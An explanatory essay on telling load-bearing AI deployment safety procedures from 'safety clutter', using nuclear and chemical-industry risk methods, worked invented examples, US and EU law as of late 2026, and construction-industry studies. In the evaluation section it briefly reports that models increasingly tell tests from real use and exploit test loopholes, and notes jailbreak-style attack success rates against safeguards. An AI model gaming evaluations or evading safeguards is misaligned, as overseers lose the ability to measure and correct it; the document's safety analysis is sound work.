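# Which safety procedures in AI deployment prevent failures, and which only cause delay

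## The safety procedures an AI model passes through

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, put each new model through tests, reviews, safeguards and approvals before they release it to the public, and they continue to monitor it afterwards. Some of these steps prevent serious harm and others mainly delay the release, but people inside a company often cannot tell which are which. Much of the research on this problem comes from airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants, which have faced it for much longer.

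A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, such as a model's ability to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A *barrier* is anything that stops a hazard from causing harm, whether a technical safeguard or a human check. A *safety procedure* is a required step, such as a check, approval or waiting period, meant to prevent or limit harm. Procedures and barriers overlap, but a filter that blocks questions about pathogens is a barrier, while a rule that engineers must attack the filter for two weeks before release is a procedure. The rule protects people only if the attacks find weaknesses and somebody then fixes them.

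Large developers write their procedures in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy on how the developer tests its most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and what protections it then applies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Most use if-then rules. The developer sets a threshold of dangerous ability in advance, tests whether the model reaches it, and if so holds the model back until certain protections are in place. All twelve cover protections at release. Nine set thresholds of ability, and nine state conditions under which the company would halt a release, though Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR counted.

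### From the end of training to release

Training produces a file of numbers, the *model weights*, which determine how the model responds. Developers have to protect this file before they start testing the model, because a thief who copies it can run the model without any filters and remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body of leading developers, notes that retraining on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to remove it. Every later safety procedure therefore depends on weight security, which eleven of the twelve frameworks include.

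The next step is *capability evaluations*, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Without them, a developer could release a model with a dangerous ability nobody knew about. Evaluators may ask the model questions designed with biologists and compare its answers with those of experts. They may also run uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do at a task with the model than without it. The results are then compared with a threshold. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

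An evaluation protects people only if it changes what the developer does next, as happened in 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to a review that some thirty governments support, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger protections to new models. The companies acted after their tests failed to rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, although the tests had not shown that the models would do so.

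Evaluations can also underestimate a model's abilities if testers prompt it badly, and seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to try to draw out everything the model can do. A newer problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the following year's full report, warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

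If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds barriers. One is the *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful content. It is meant for cases where a user gets around the main model's training to refuse, for instance by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to elicit harm from a model. Developers do it on the bare model and again with the safeguards switched on, since a safeguard can look sound merely because nobody has attacked it hard. Determined attackers usually find a weakness. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that prompt injection, which uses inputs crafted to get round safeguards, succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 when the attacker had ten tries. The rate was falling slowly.

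Some developers also give the model to outside testers, such as METR or a government body like the UK AI Security Institute. These testers can catch problems that the developer's own staff have overlooked or would rather not find. How much they catch depends on their access to the model and their time with it, and a launch date can shorten that time.

The findings go into a *system card* or *model card*, a document on what the developer tested and what it found. Documentation guards against reliance on a model whose limits only its makers know. Business customers, public officials and the executives who must approve the release all rely on the document. The last step is executive sign-off, in which somebody with the authority to refuse the release must review the remaining risk and accept it. Without this step, a model can launch by default with a bad result left unread in an appendix.

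### After release

In a *staged rollout*, the developer releases the model to a small share of users first and widens access if no fault appears. This keeps faults that the developer did not foresee, and that appear only in real use, from reaching everyone at once. The Frontier Model Forum groups staged rollouts with user verification and tiered access, under which a vetted laboratory might get abilities that the general public does not.

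*Monitoring* continues for as long as people use the model. Staff and automated tools check its traffic for misuse that the filters missed and for behaviour that did not appear in testing. When they find either, the company begins *incident response*, following a plan agreed beforehand that sets out who may restrict or withdraw the model and whom the company must tell. The plan is meant to keep a small breach from growing while managers argue about who can act.

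The developer may then retrain the model, give it new tools or connect it to other software, and any of these changes can make earlier test results worthless. Nine of the twelve frameworks specify when or how often evaluations must happen. Someone still has to decide how big a change must be before the model repeats the sequence from the start. For a developer that ships updates every few weeks, that decision determines most of the cost of its safety work.

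Bengio and colleagues depict safety procedures as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. They judge that every current technique has flaws, but that several used together can protect much better than any single one.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Most of this sequence began as voluntary practice, and much of it still is. The European Union has gone furthest in requiring the tests themselves. Since August 2025, Article 55 of its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Under the passage that METR reproduces, its signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one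 the model has not yet reached.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but does not yet bind anyone. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The text that the New York State Senate publishes covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they

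- set and assess thresholds of dangerous ability,
- apply protections and review whether they are adequate before release,
- use third parties to assess risks and protections, and
- secure unreleased weights.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Every developer of such a model, large or not, has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if somebody's life is in immediate danger. The definition of an incident is narrow in places. For example, theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

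The New York law sets no particular test, passing score or waiting period. A report on each new model must appear before or at release, so it need not delay anything. The report must state how far outside evaluators took part, even if they took no part at all. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which makes steps it adopted voluntarily enforceable. The company can still drop a step, but it must publish any material change to the framework within thirty days and justify it. This makes careless abandonment harder, and it may also make companies more cautious about what they promise.

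A similar law takes effect in Illinois at the start of 2027 and also requires independent audits of compliance. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a report that the sponsor of the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. For now, American developers decide for themselves how hard to red-team a model, whether to put a classifier in front of it and how slowly to release it. None of the three laws, including the European one, mentions staged rollout.

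### Two errors and their costs

Because so much is left to a developer's own judgement, the developer can drop a procedure that was needed or keep one that does nothing.

Dropping a needed procedure harms users and outsiders, most of whom had no say in the decision. The New York law indicates the scale of harm legislators have in mind. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than a billion dollars in property damage.

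Keeping a useless procedure wastes money and time, and delays the benefits people would get from the model. Some safeguards also permanently make the model less useful. The Frontier Model Forum points out that training data on pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines as well as weapons, and that removing all of it would badly damage the model's usefulness in medicine and science. That loss may be justified if the protection works, but a protection that anybody can get round hinders vaccine researchers without stopping attackers. Managers notice the loss of staff attention least. An engineer who spends a week on a form that nobody reads is not looking for holes in a classifier that week, so a useless procedure can itself cause harm.

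Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" in their 2026 report. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Why the errors are hard to avoid

Severe failures are rare, so companies learn slowly from experience which procedures prevent them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one release in 500 would end in disaster without a certain review and one in 1,000 with it. The review halves the risk, yet the chance of no disasters in a hundred releases is about 90 per cent with it and about 82 per cent without it. A company that had abolished the review would very probably see nothing go wrong, and might conclude that the review had been a waste of time. Similarly, a company that had kept a worthless review might credit it for a clean record.

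Procedures also overlap. If monitoring catches an attack that the classifier missed, nobody is harmed and the classifier looks unnecessary. Monitoring can look unnecessary too, because it has nothing to report when the classifier blocks an attack first. For this reason, developers test safeguards both separately and together. According to the Frontier Model Forum, separate tests locate the weakness in a component, while combined tests can reveal failures that occur even when each component works properly alone. Neither kind of test directly measures how much worse outcomes would be if one step were removed and the rest stayed, which is what a manager usually wants to know.

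The people who judge whether a safety review is useful may have a stake in the answer. A product team has reason to dismiss a review that delays its launch by three weeks, and the safety team that designed the review has reason to defend it, since its budget may depend on it. Both may be sincere. Outside reviewers have less at stake, but they depend on what the developer lets them see. New York is about to try outside review through a new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems independently and, as Infobae reports, help the state review companies' frameworks.

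## What makes a procedure load-bearing

A procedure is *load-bearing* if removing it, with all else unchanged, would materially raise the expected harm. The term comes from building, where removing a load-bearing wall, unlike a partition, can bring down the roof. To apply the definition, a developer has to compare outcomes with and without the procedure, but it observes only one of the two.

An invented company makes the comparison easier to follow. Its new models arrive each year with ten hazardous defects between them, such as a way to get help with a cyberattack. Evaluation before release misses 20 per cent of the defects, and engineers fix the ones it finds. A safeguard classifier misses 10 per cent of those that remain, and monitoring after release misses 30 per cent of those that get past the classifier. Assume for now that the misses are independent, so that a defect that slips past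 one barrier is no likelier than any other to slip past the next. The company can then expect

10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06 harms a year,

or one about every seventeen years. Without the classifier it could expect 0.6 a year, or one about every twenty months. At this company the classifier is load-bearing.

### Legal duty, cost and recent catches

Most managers have no such numbers, so they judge a procedure by whether the law requires it, how much it costs and whether it has caught anything lately, all of which can be misleading.

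A rule written for a whole industry may do little at a particular site. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear plants faced a long list of safety changes. The owner of Big Rock Point, a plant in Michigan, calculated which of them would reduce the risk there. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text, the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, the owner won exemptions on seven items that did not significantly lower the risk, and saved over $45 million. The same analysis also identified changes that the plant did need. A company must still meet a legal requirement that it has found useless, but it can use its analysis to support a request for an exemption.

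Some valuable changes to procedures cost little. A risk assessment of another plant, Arkansas Nuclear One, led to a recommendation to stagger the quarterly tests of the station's batteries. If technicians test every battery on the same day, one repeated mistake can disable them all. Staggering the tests requires a new schedule but no new equipment.

Recent catches are the most persuasive of the three signs because a catch proves that the hazard is real and that the barrier can stop it, but not that harm would otherwise have followed. At the invented company, evaluation catches eight defects a year, the classifier 1.8, and monitoring 0.14, or one every seven years. The later barriers would stop nearly all of the eight defects caught by evaluation, so dropping evaluation would add 0.24 harms a year, while dropping the classifier would add 0.54. Monitoring comes last, so each of its catches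 prevents a harm, though a manager who looked at a single year's log would probably think it did nothing.

### Importance measures in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers make this comparison with a *probabilistic risk assessment*, which lists the combinations of faults that could lead to an accident and adds up their probabilities. The usual result is the expected frequency of reactor core damage, which the NRC manual puts at between one in ten thousand and one in a million per reactor per year. Engineers then change one item in the model and recalculate the total.

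Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two measures of how much a single feature matters. Vesely and Davis (1985), in *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, applied such measures to human actions as well as equipment, so they suit reviews and approvals too. Let R<sub>0</sub> stand for the present risk, R<sup>+</sup> for the risk if the feature has failed, and R<sup>−</sup> for the risk if it never fails. Then

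- risk achievement worth = R<sup>+</sup> / R<sub>0</sub>
- risk reduction worth = R<sub>0</sub> / R<sup>−</sup>
- Fussell-Vesely importance = (R<sub>0</sub> − R<sup>−</sup>) / R<sub>0</sub>

*Risk achievement worth*, the factor by which risk would grow without the feature, is the closest of three common measures to the definition of load-bearing. *Risk reduction worth* is the factor by which risk would fall if the feature were perfect, so it helps engineers choose what to improve. *Fussell-Vesely importance* expresses that reduction as a share of current risk.

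At the invented company, risk achievement worth is 10 for the classifier, 5 for evaluation and 3.3 for monitoring. A perfect barrier at any of these three points would stop every defect, so all three barriers have the same Fussell-Vesely importance (1) and the same risk reduction worth (infinite).

*Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that a feature's risk achievement worth can never exceed one divided by its probability of failure. The classifier fails one time in ten, so its score cannot exceed 10. An unreliable barrier cannot score high because the present risk already includes the effects of its frequent failures.

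A high score can also be a sign that a system depends too much on one feature. In an example from Vrbanić and colleagues, a single safety feature fails one time in ten and has no backup. Engineers can halve the risk by making the feature twice as reliable, which raises its risk achievement worth from 10 to 20. They can also halve it by adding a second feature that fails half the time, which leaves the first feature's score at 10. Both designs have the same total risk, but the first relies entirely on one feature staying as reliable as it was when engineers measured it.

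The threshold for a "material" rise in risk is a matter of convention. Vrbanić and colleagues cite nuclear guidelines that set it at a risk achievement worth of 2. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the regulator, the expert panel known as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described a scheme in which a score above 2 needed support from the Fussell-Vesely measure, while a score above 100 was enough alone. Other schemes used different thresholds. The committee called such definitions somewhat arbitrary and preferred, wherever possible, to calculate a decision's effect on total risk.

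It also warned that an assessment that leaves out fires or human error distorts every measure engineers derive from it. A more basic problem for AI developers is that they rarely know their real miss rates.

### What counts as a barrier in a chemical plant

Chemical companies often use a simpler method, *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). A committee of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, developed the first book on it between 1997 and 2000, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026). Analysts take one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a failed cooling pump and a burst vessel. They estimate how often the cause occurs, multiply that by the probability that each layer fails, and compare the result with the risk the company has decided to tolerate.

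Multiplying failure rates quickly gives reassuringly small numbers. Four safeguards that each fail one time in ten appear to cut a risk ten-thousandfold. The method therefore restricts which safeguards can be counted, and *Protection Layers*, a page on an engineers' forum, lists four tests for them.

A layer must be *specific*, meaning it can prevent or limit the particular consequence being considered. Primatech, a safety consultancy, points out that the same safeguard may count as a layer in one scenario but not in another. For example, a classifier that screens questions about pathogens does not protect against theft of the model weights.

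A load-bearing procedure must be *independent*, so that neither the failure of another layer nor the initiating event can disable it. A table that AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, publishes from the method's handbook allows credit for a plant's ordinary control system only if that system has no part in the initiating event. Some AI safeguards would have trouble meeting this requirement. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a classifier can be another copy of the model it screens, and an input that misleads one copy may well mislead the other.

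A layer must also be *dependable*, meaning that its probability of failure is known and tolerably low. The same table lists one failure in a hundred demands for a pressure relief valve, if its design, inspection and maintenance are adequate. It lists one in ten for the control system, the same rate assumed for the hypothetical classifier.

The last test is whether a layer is *auditable*, meaning that someone can check from records or trials that it works. Executive sign-off fails this test if nobody can find out afterwards what the executive read.

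Even when analysts follow the rules, layer of protection analysis (LOPA) gives only a rough estimate of risk. *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* claims accuracy only to an order of magnitude, and still rates the judgement of an experienced team as the best method for most scenarios. *LOPA: Friend or Foe* warns that the method looks simple enough for anyone to use and can give a false sense of security.

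### When two barriers share a fault

Independence is the test that barriers most easily fail unnoticed. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that defeats several barriers at once. In one case from the NRC manual, silt got into a reactor's service water system. The system had spare valves in case one failed, but the same silt could block them all. Many other safety systems depended on that water, so the likelihood of core damage rose significantly.

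In AI development, two barriers may fail together because both depend on the same *threat model*, an account of who might misuse a model and how. The Frontier Model Forum explains that threat modelling guides both the choice of safeguards and the tests of whether they work. If the modellers overlook a kind of attack, the evaluators may not test for it and the engineers may not train the classifier to block it. Both barriers then perform well in the company's tests, even though neither addresses that attack.

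Suppose that 5 per cent of the invented company's defects lie outside the threat model that evaluation and classifier share, and that both always miss them. The earlier miss rates still hold for the other 95 per cent, and monitoring works equally well on both kinds. The company now suffers

- 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 harms a year from defects outside the threat model, and
- 9.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.057 from all the others.

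The total is 0.207, more than three times the original estimate, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from one defect in twenty. The next table compares the effects of removing each barrier.

| Barrier removed | Risk multiplied by, if misses are independent | Added harms a year | Risk multiplied by, with the shared blind spot | Added harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 5 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 0.228 |
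| Classifier | 10 | 0.54 | 3.5 | 0.513 |
| Monitoring | 3.3 | 0.14 | 3.3 | 0.483 |

The factors for evaluation and the classifier fall sharply, leaving evaluation barely above the nuclear industry's threshold of 2. They fall mainly because the risk they are compared with has grown, while the number of harms that each prevents hardly changes. Monitoring's factor stays at 3.3, but the harm it prevents more than triples because it is now the only barrier against the overlooked defects. A manager who looked only at the factors would miss this, which is a good reason to follow the advisory committee and also calculate the change in total risk.

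The blind spot also makes extending the threat model more useful than improving the classifier. A classifier that caught everything in the threat model would lower the risk from 0.207 to 0.15. Extending the threat model to the missing 5 per cent would lower it to 0.06, even if no barrier's miss rate improved.

Strict layer of protection analysis would give the classifier no credit, because it is not independent of evaluation, and would put the risk at 0.6. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* describes this dilemma in chemical plants, where treating partly dependent layers as independent is too optimistic and ignoring them is too pessimistic. Here the optimistic estimate, 0.06, is about three times too low, and the pessimistic one, 0.6, is about three times too high. A developer who knows only that its barriers overlap somewhat, which is probably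 the usual case, should calculate both.

### Weighing the harm against the delay

A load-bearing procedure can still cost more than it is worth. On a simple cost test, a developer keeps a procedure if

added harms a year without it × cost of one harm > yearly cost of the procedure.

If evaluation costs the invented company $20 million a year in delayed releases, and dropping it would add 0.228 harms a year with the shared blind spot, it pays for itself only if a harm costs more than about $88 million ($20 million divided by 0.228). If the defects lead to embarrassing headlines and some refunds, the company should look for something cheaper. If a defect could cause $1 billion of damage, the level used for catastrophic risk in New York's law, evaluation prevents $228 million of expected harm a year at a cost of $20 million.

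Whether a procedure is worth keeping depends mostly on how severe the harm it is meant to prevent would be, which is also what people are least likely to agree on. It also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A company that ignores harm to outsiders will drop procedures the public would want it to keep, and one that ignores what customers lose by waiting will keep too many.

### Three hard cases

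The definition gives an odd result when two checks duplicate each other. If two teams review every release for the same faults and each finds all of them, removing either team changes nothing, so neither is load-bearing. Yet removing both lets every fault through. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted the same difficulty with reactor parts, which may matter as a group even if no single part does. To avoid this problem, a company can test the group as a whole before cutting any of it. Once one team is gone, the other becomes load-bearing, so the company has to recalculate before it cuts again.

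Partial overlap between barriers can cause the same mistake. If a harm costs the invented company $50 million and monitoring costs $30 million a year, dropping evaluation alone saves $20 million and adds $11 million in expected harm. Dropping monitoring alone saves $30 million and adds $24 million. Each cut looks sensible, and two departments might propose them in the same budget round. Together, the cuts save $50 million but add $62 million in expected harm, because each barrier had been catching what the other missed.

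*On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) links reliability measures to values from game theory, which can be used to divide credit among teams. The best known of these, the Shapley value, averages what a member adds over every order in which the group could have formed. Two identical teams get half the credit each. That may be a fair way to share out a bonus, but a manager can't use it to decide whether one of the teams can be removed.

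The second case is a check that works by *deterrence*. A laboratory might audit a random sample of its employees' access to the model weights and find no abuse in three years. The audits may have discouraged every would-be thief, or there may never have been one. The definition still works if "everything else unchanged" refers only to the other procedures, so that people can change their behavior when a check is removed. If product teams at the invented company became careless after it dropped evaluation, and sent out twenty defects a year rather than ten, the risk would be multiplied by 4.2 instead of 2.1.

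For the same reason, a failed check differs from an abolished one. NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines risk achievement worth by assuming that a feature has failed or is always unavailable. A reactor pump has the same effect on the core whether it is broken or was never there, but an audit that has secretly stopped may go on deterring people for months, until management publicly cancels it.

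The last hard case is a record that is useful only after an accident. A log of conversations with a model does not block the first attack, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can use logs to find patterns that real-time detection misses and to understand a classifier's blind spots. The invented company's monitoring catches a defect from outside the threat model about once every three years, and such a defect causes harm about once every seven years. If engineers can trace either event in the log and correct the threat model, the yearly risk falls from 0.207 towards 0.06.

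Whether the log is load-bearing therefore depends on the period considered and on whether anyone reads it. It prevents almost no failures over one release, but over ten years it may prevent more than a better classifier would. If nobody reads it, keeping it is *safety clutter*, work done in the name of safety that does not contribute to the safety of operations.

### Whether extra barriers can make things worse

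The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a safety barrier can do harm, a possibility which the calculations so far do not include. He held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and where one fault quickly leads to the next. Each added safety device brings new parts and interactions, so it can cause accidents or hide a developing fault from the operators.

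*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) applies this kind of argument to nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan, a political scientist, gave three reasons why more guards might mean less security. The first is common-mode error, another name for common-cause failure. A new guard may be an insider who lets thieves in, defeating the other guards too. The second is *social shirking*, in which people take less care because they expect a colleague to catch the problem. The third is *overcompensation*, in which an organisation that feels safer takes bigger risks.

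Shirking alone can cancel the benefit of a new check. Suppose the invented company adds a second evaluation team, which misses half of the defects that reach it. If the first team still misses 20 per cent of the defects inside the threat model, only 10 per cent get past both teams. If the first team relaxes and misses 40 per cent, 20 per cent get past both, the same as with one team, but the company now pays for two. If the monitoring staff relax too, the risk is higher than it was with one team. Overcompensation would be, for example, giving a model access to more powerful tools because it now has another filter.

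Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* had reached a more hopeful view. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people did dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. Redundancy helped them do this. On a carrier's flight deck, several people watch the same landing and check one another aloud, and even a junior sailor can stop it. On this view, duplication works if staff train constantly, report their own mistakes and feel responsible for the whole operation, all of which discourage shirking.

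A weakness of the research is that it began with organisations that already had good records, and others may have had the same habits and failed. AI developers also have much less chance to build up such habits than a carrier crew, which repeats the same operation thousands of times. A developer releases a handful of major models a year and changes its methods between them.

Sagan's argument has limits too. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system and supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism would work as described, but not how often it occurs in real organisations. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, adds that a larger force may weaken guards' belief that they are valued members of a team, and cites interviews suggesting this happened at some American plants. But he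 concludes that such arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards might still make a plant substantially safer.

That conclusion seems right for AI developers too. The objection does not justify removing existing barriers wholesale, but anyone who proposes a new one should be able to say which failures it would catch that the others miss, and how the people around it are likely to change their behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum mentions one method that could help, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, which looks for hazards in the way components interact even when none of them fails. It is not yet common practice among AI developers.

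## Safety work that does not make operations safer

The invented company's barriers each catch something, but real organisations also keep procedures that catch nothing, sometimes for years. These procedures are a form of safety clutter, a term that the safety researchers Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker introduced in 2018. They also apply it to documents, roles and activities, and judge each by whether it contributes to the safety of operations. How tedious or lively a form or meeting is therefore does not affect whether it counts as clutter.

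### How clutter builds up

The group never ran a dedicated study of clutter. Drew Rae explained its method in a 2023 interview, *How to reduce safety clutter*, on the podcast Safety Labs by Slice. Researchers had spent weeks or months on work sites for other projects, watching people work and sitting in on managers' meetings. They pooled their observations, looked for patterns, and asked safety staff in several organisations what they would dispute in the tentative conclusions. This is a good way to discover and describe a problem, but it cannot show how much of an organisation's safety work is clutter. People who are fed up with paperwork are also unlikely to dispute that there is too much of it.

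The 2018 paper identifies three mechanisms that produce clutter, one of which is *duplication*. In the worst case the researchers found, a subcontractor's worker had to attend five inductions (safety briefings for newcomers) before he could start. The client and the contractor each gave a general induction and one for the project, and the site gave its own. Each organisation expected auditors to ask for its own record, so none could rely on the others' inductions. Even duplicates, which look like the safest thing to cut, can leave a gap if the client and the contractor each drop a briefing because the other gives it.

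*Generalisation* means applying a rule outside the setting it was made for. For example, a course required for everyone on a hazardous site is also required for cleaners who never leave the office. Rae also repeats a story about a manager who had to confirm that a site complied with all ten of his company's safety rules, including the one on working at height. Nobody there was working at height, so he asked someone to put up a ladder. If the story is true, the check introduced a small hazard that the site had not had before.

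*Over-specification* means writing a procedure in increasing detail, usually by adding a step each time something goes wrong. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian safety inspectors, mentions a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. The extra steps also apply to fewer and fewer jobs. Rae gives the example of a vehicle check that requires the driver of an electric car to confirm that the fuel cap is on, so the driver can either lie on the form or do something absurd every morning.

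All three mechanisms depend on organisations finding it easier to add safety work than to remove it. Rae became interested in clutter when a general manager for safety complained to him about the "Take 5", a short checklist that workers fill in before a task to spot hazards. The manager could have introduced the checklist overnight without evidence that it worked, but to remove it he would have needed the board's approval and evidence that it did not work.

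Organisations also have more occasions to add safety requirements than to remove them. Accident investigations and audits regularly produce new requirements and hardly ever recommend doing less. Rae knows of one famous exception, the inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail crash in London, which he says listed the accumulation of railway rules among the causes. Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a colleague of Rae's, calls the result a "ratchet effect" in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*. He reports that managers in every organisation the group studied demanded strong evidence before removing a safety activity but none before adding one.

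Fear of blame probably explains much of this. If an accident follows the removal of a check, people will ask who removed it, but nobody investigates the hours lost to a check that did nothing. Even good evidence may not overcome this fear. Rae had hoped controlled trials would let companies drop useless activities, but he found that companies that had helped run such trials kept the activities anyway.

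New York requires large developers to justify changes to their safety frameworks, which may strengthen companies' tendency to add procedures and rarely remove them. The rule covers additions as well as cuts, but a company will find it much easier to justify an addition.

### What safety work is for

A procedure that does not protect anyone may still serve some other purpose. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes two things that people often treat as one. *Safety work* is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits and training. The *safety of work* is the prevention of injury. Safety work may contribute to it, but only indirectly. In their talk to inspectors, Provan and Rae give the example of an induction, which has to change what workers know, change how they act later, and thereby make the job safer. If any step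 fails, the company has done the safety work without improving the safety of work.

Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance. Injuries are rare and prevention is hard to measure, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead of evidence that work is safe. A critical blog post, *Smoke screen safety*, lists the four kinds of safety work in their model. People affirm that they value safety, prove it to outsiders, administer rules, and change the physical conditions of work. Only the last acts directly on a hazard. The blogger objects that these categories leave out helping people deal with risk, which is what the blogger thinks safety should be about.

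Reassurance is one purpose of safety work. Many companies open meetings with a "safety moment", a short remark or story about safety. Rae has never met anyone who seriously believes that this prevents accidents. He thinks it gives people five minutes in which safety comes first, before they make decisions that trade safety against cost and time. Companies also use safety work to show customers and regulators that they care. Rae and Provan think that without this work, a company could not convince them that it was doing enough, and they might not let it operate.

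The researchers disagree with many practitioners about how well paperwork works as a legal defence. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) quotes an employers' representative who blames clutter on companies that ask lawyers how to avoid punishment. It also reports a regulator's view that firms keep outdated policies because they fear being held to account if they change one and an accident follows. Rae, who is not a lawyer, doubts that paperwork gives much protection. He says a prosecutor would welcome proof that a company filled in forms only to cover itself, and that it makes little sense to spend $100,000 to avoid a possible $50,000 fine. He suspects that people who mention the law are often afraid of criticism, or of having done the wrong thing.

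He is equally sceptical when companies say that a regulator requires a form. Regulators have told him that they did not want documents that companies thought were required. A developer can check by asking the regulator. But some legal duties in AI are real. New York can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, even if the step it skipped was useless.

A company can have good reasons to keep safety work that protects nobody. A customer may refuse to sign a contract without a certificate, and some of the long documentation that AI developers publish may serve a similar purpose. But the company should count the benefit as a sale or as legal compliance. In the cost test, it should count such a procedure as preventing no harm. A manager who counts it as a barrier will think the company is safer than it is.

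### Two studies of the construction industry

Construction companies do a great deal of safety work and still have many deaths. Lim and colleagues at RMIT University note that the industry employed 9 per cent of Australian workers but had 23 per cent of work-related deaths in 2023. They interviewed 18 people for 60 to 90 minutes each: nine from contractors, three from trade unions, two from clients, two from safety regulators, one employers' representative and one consultant.

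The interviewees described three kinds of clutter. Some practices never had a protective purpose beyond showing compliance, some had nothing to do with how people actually worked, and some had a sound purpose but had grown too large to be useful. For example, Australian builders must write a "safe work method statement" for high-risk jobs, and one union official had seen one that was 32 pages long. The employers' representative said that because nobody reads the long statements, companies add a Take 5 card that covers the same hazards, and keep the statements as well.

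The interviews also show why one company cannot easily solve the problem alone. One contractor reported nine audits in 20 days. Another said he kept rewriting his safety system because outside auditors disagreed about what it should contain. A company that shortens its documents may have to lengthen them again for the next client.

*Safety clutter*, published by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues in June 2026, reports a larger study based mainly at the University of Colorado Boulder. The researchers held three day-long discussions with a panel of 29 construction safety experts. One researcher then shadowed crews at 11 building and utility sites for about 200 hours, with 26 participants. Workers in a trial run had found it hard to discuss clutter in the abstract, so the researcher asked about whatever they were doing then, such as who needed a form and how long it took. Helen Lingard of RMIT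 worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

The Colorado group mainly concludes that clutter is usually one aspect of an activity rather than the whole activity. A briefing before a job may be valuable even if half of the form that goes with it is not. The group calls such waste *conditional clutter*, because better design or timing could remove it and leave a useful practice. *Pure clutter* is waste that no change in delivery would fix, because the idea behind it is wrong or out of date.

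| Kind of clutter | What is wrong | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: excessive | The activity is too complicated, too frequent or repeated | Four departments must sign a permit, though only one has relevant oversight |
| Conditional: irrelevant | It involves the wrong people, time or place, or nobody uses the result | One person gets a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read |
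| Conditional: inaccessible | People cannot reach the useful part, or cannot find it among the rest | Lessons from past incidents sit in quarterly PDF files without bookmarks |
| Pure: invalid | The activity rests on a false assumption or has outlived its purpose | New workers get training on hazards that the job no longer involves |

The group singles out the false assumption that a low overall injury rate means a low risk of death. Most recorded injuries are minor and have different causes from fatal ones. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it treated a drop in minor complaints as evidence that catastrophic misuse had become less likely.

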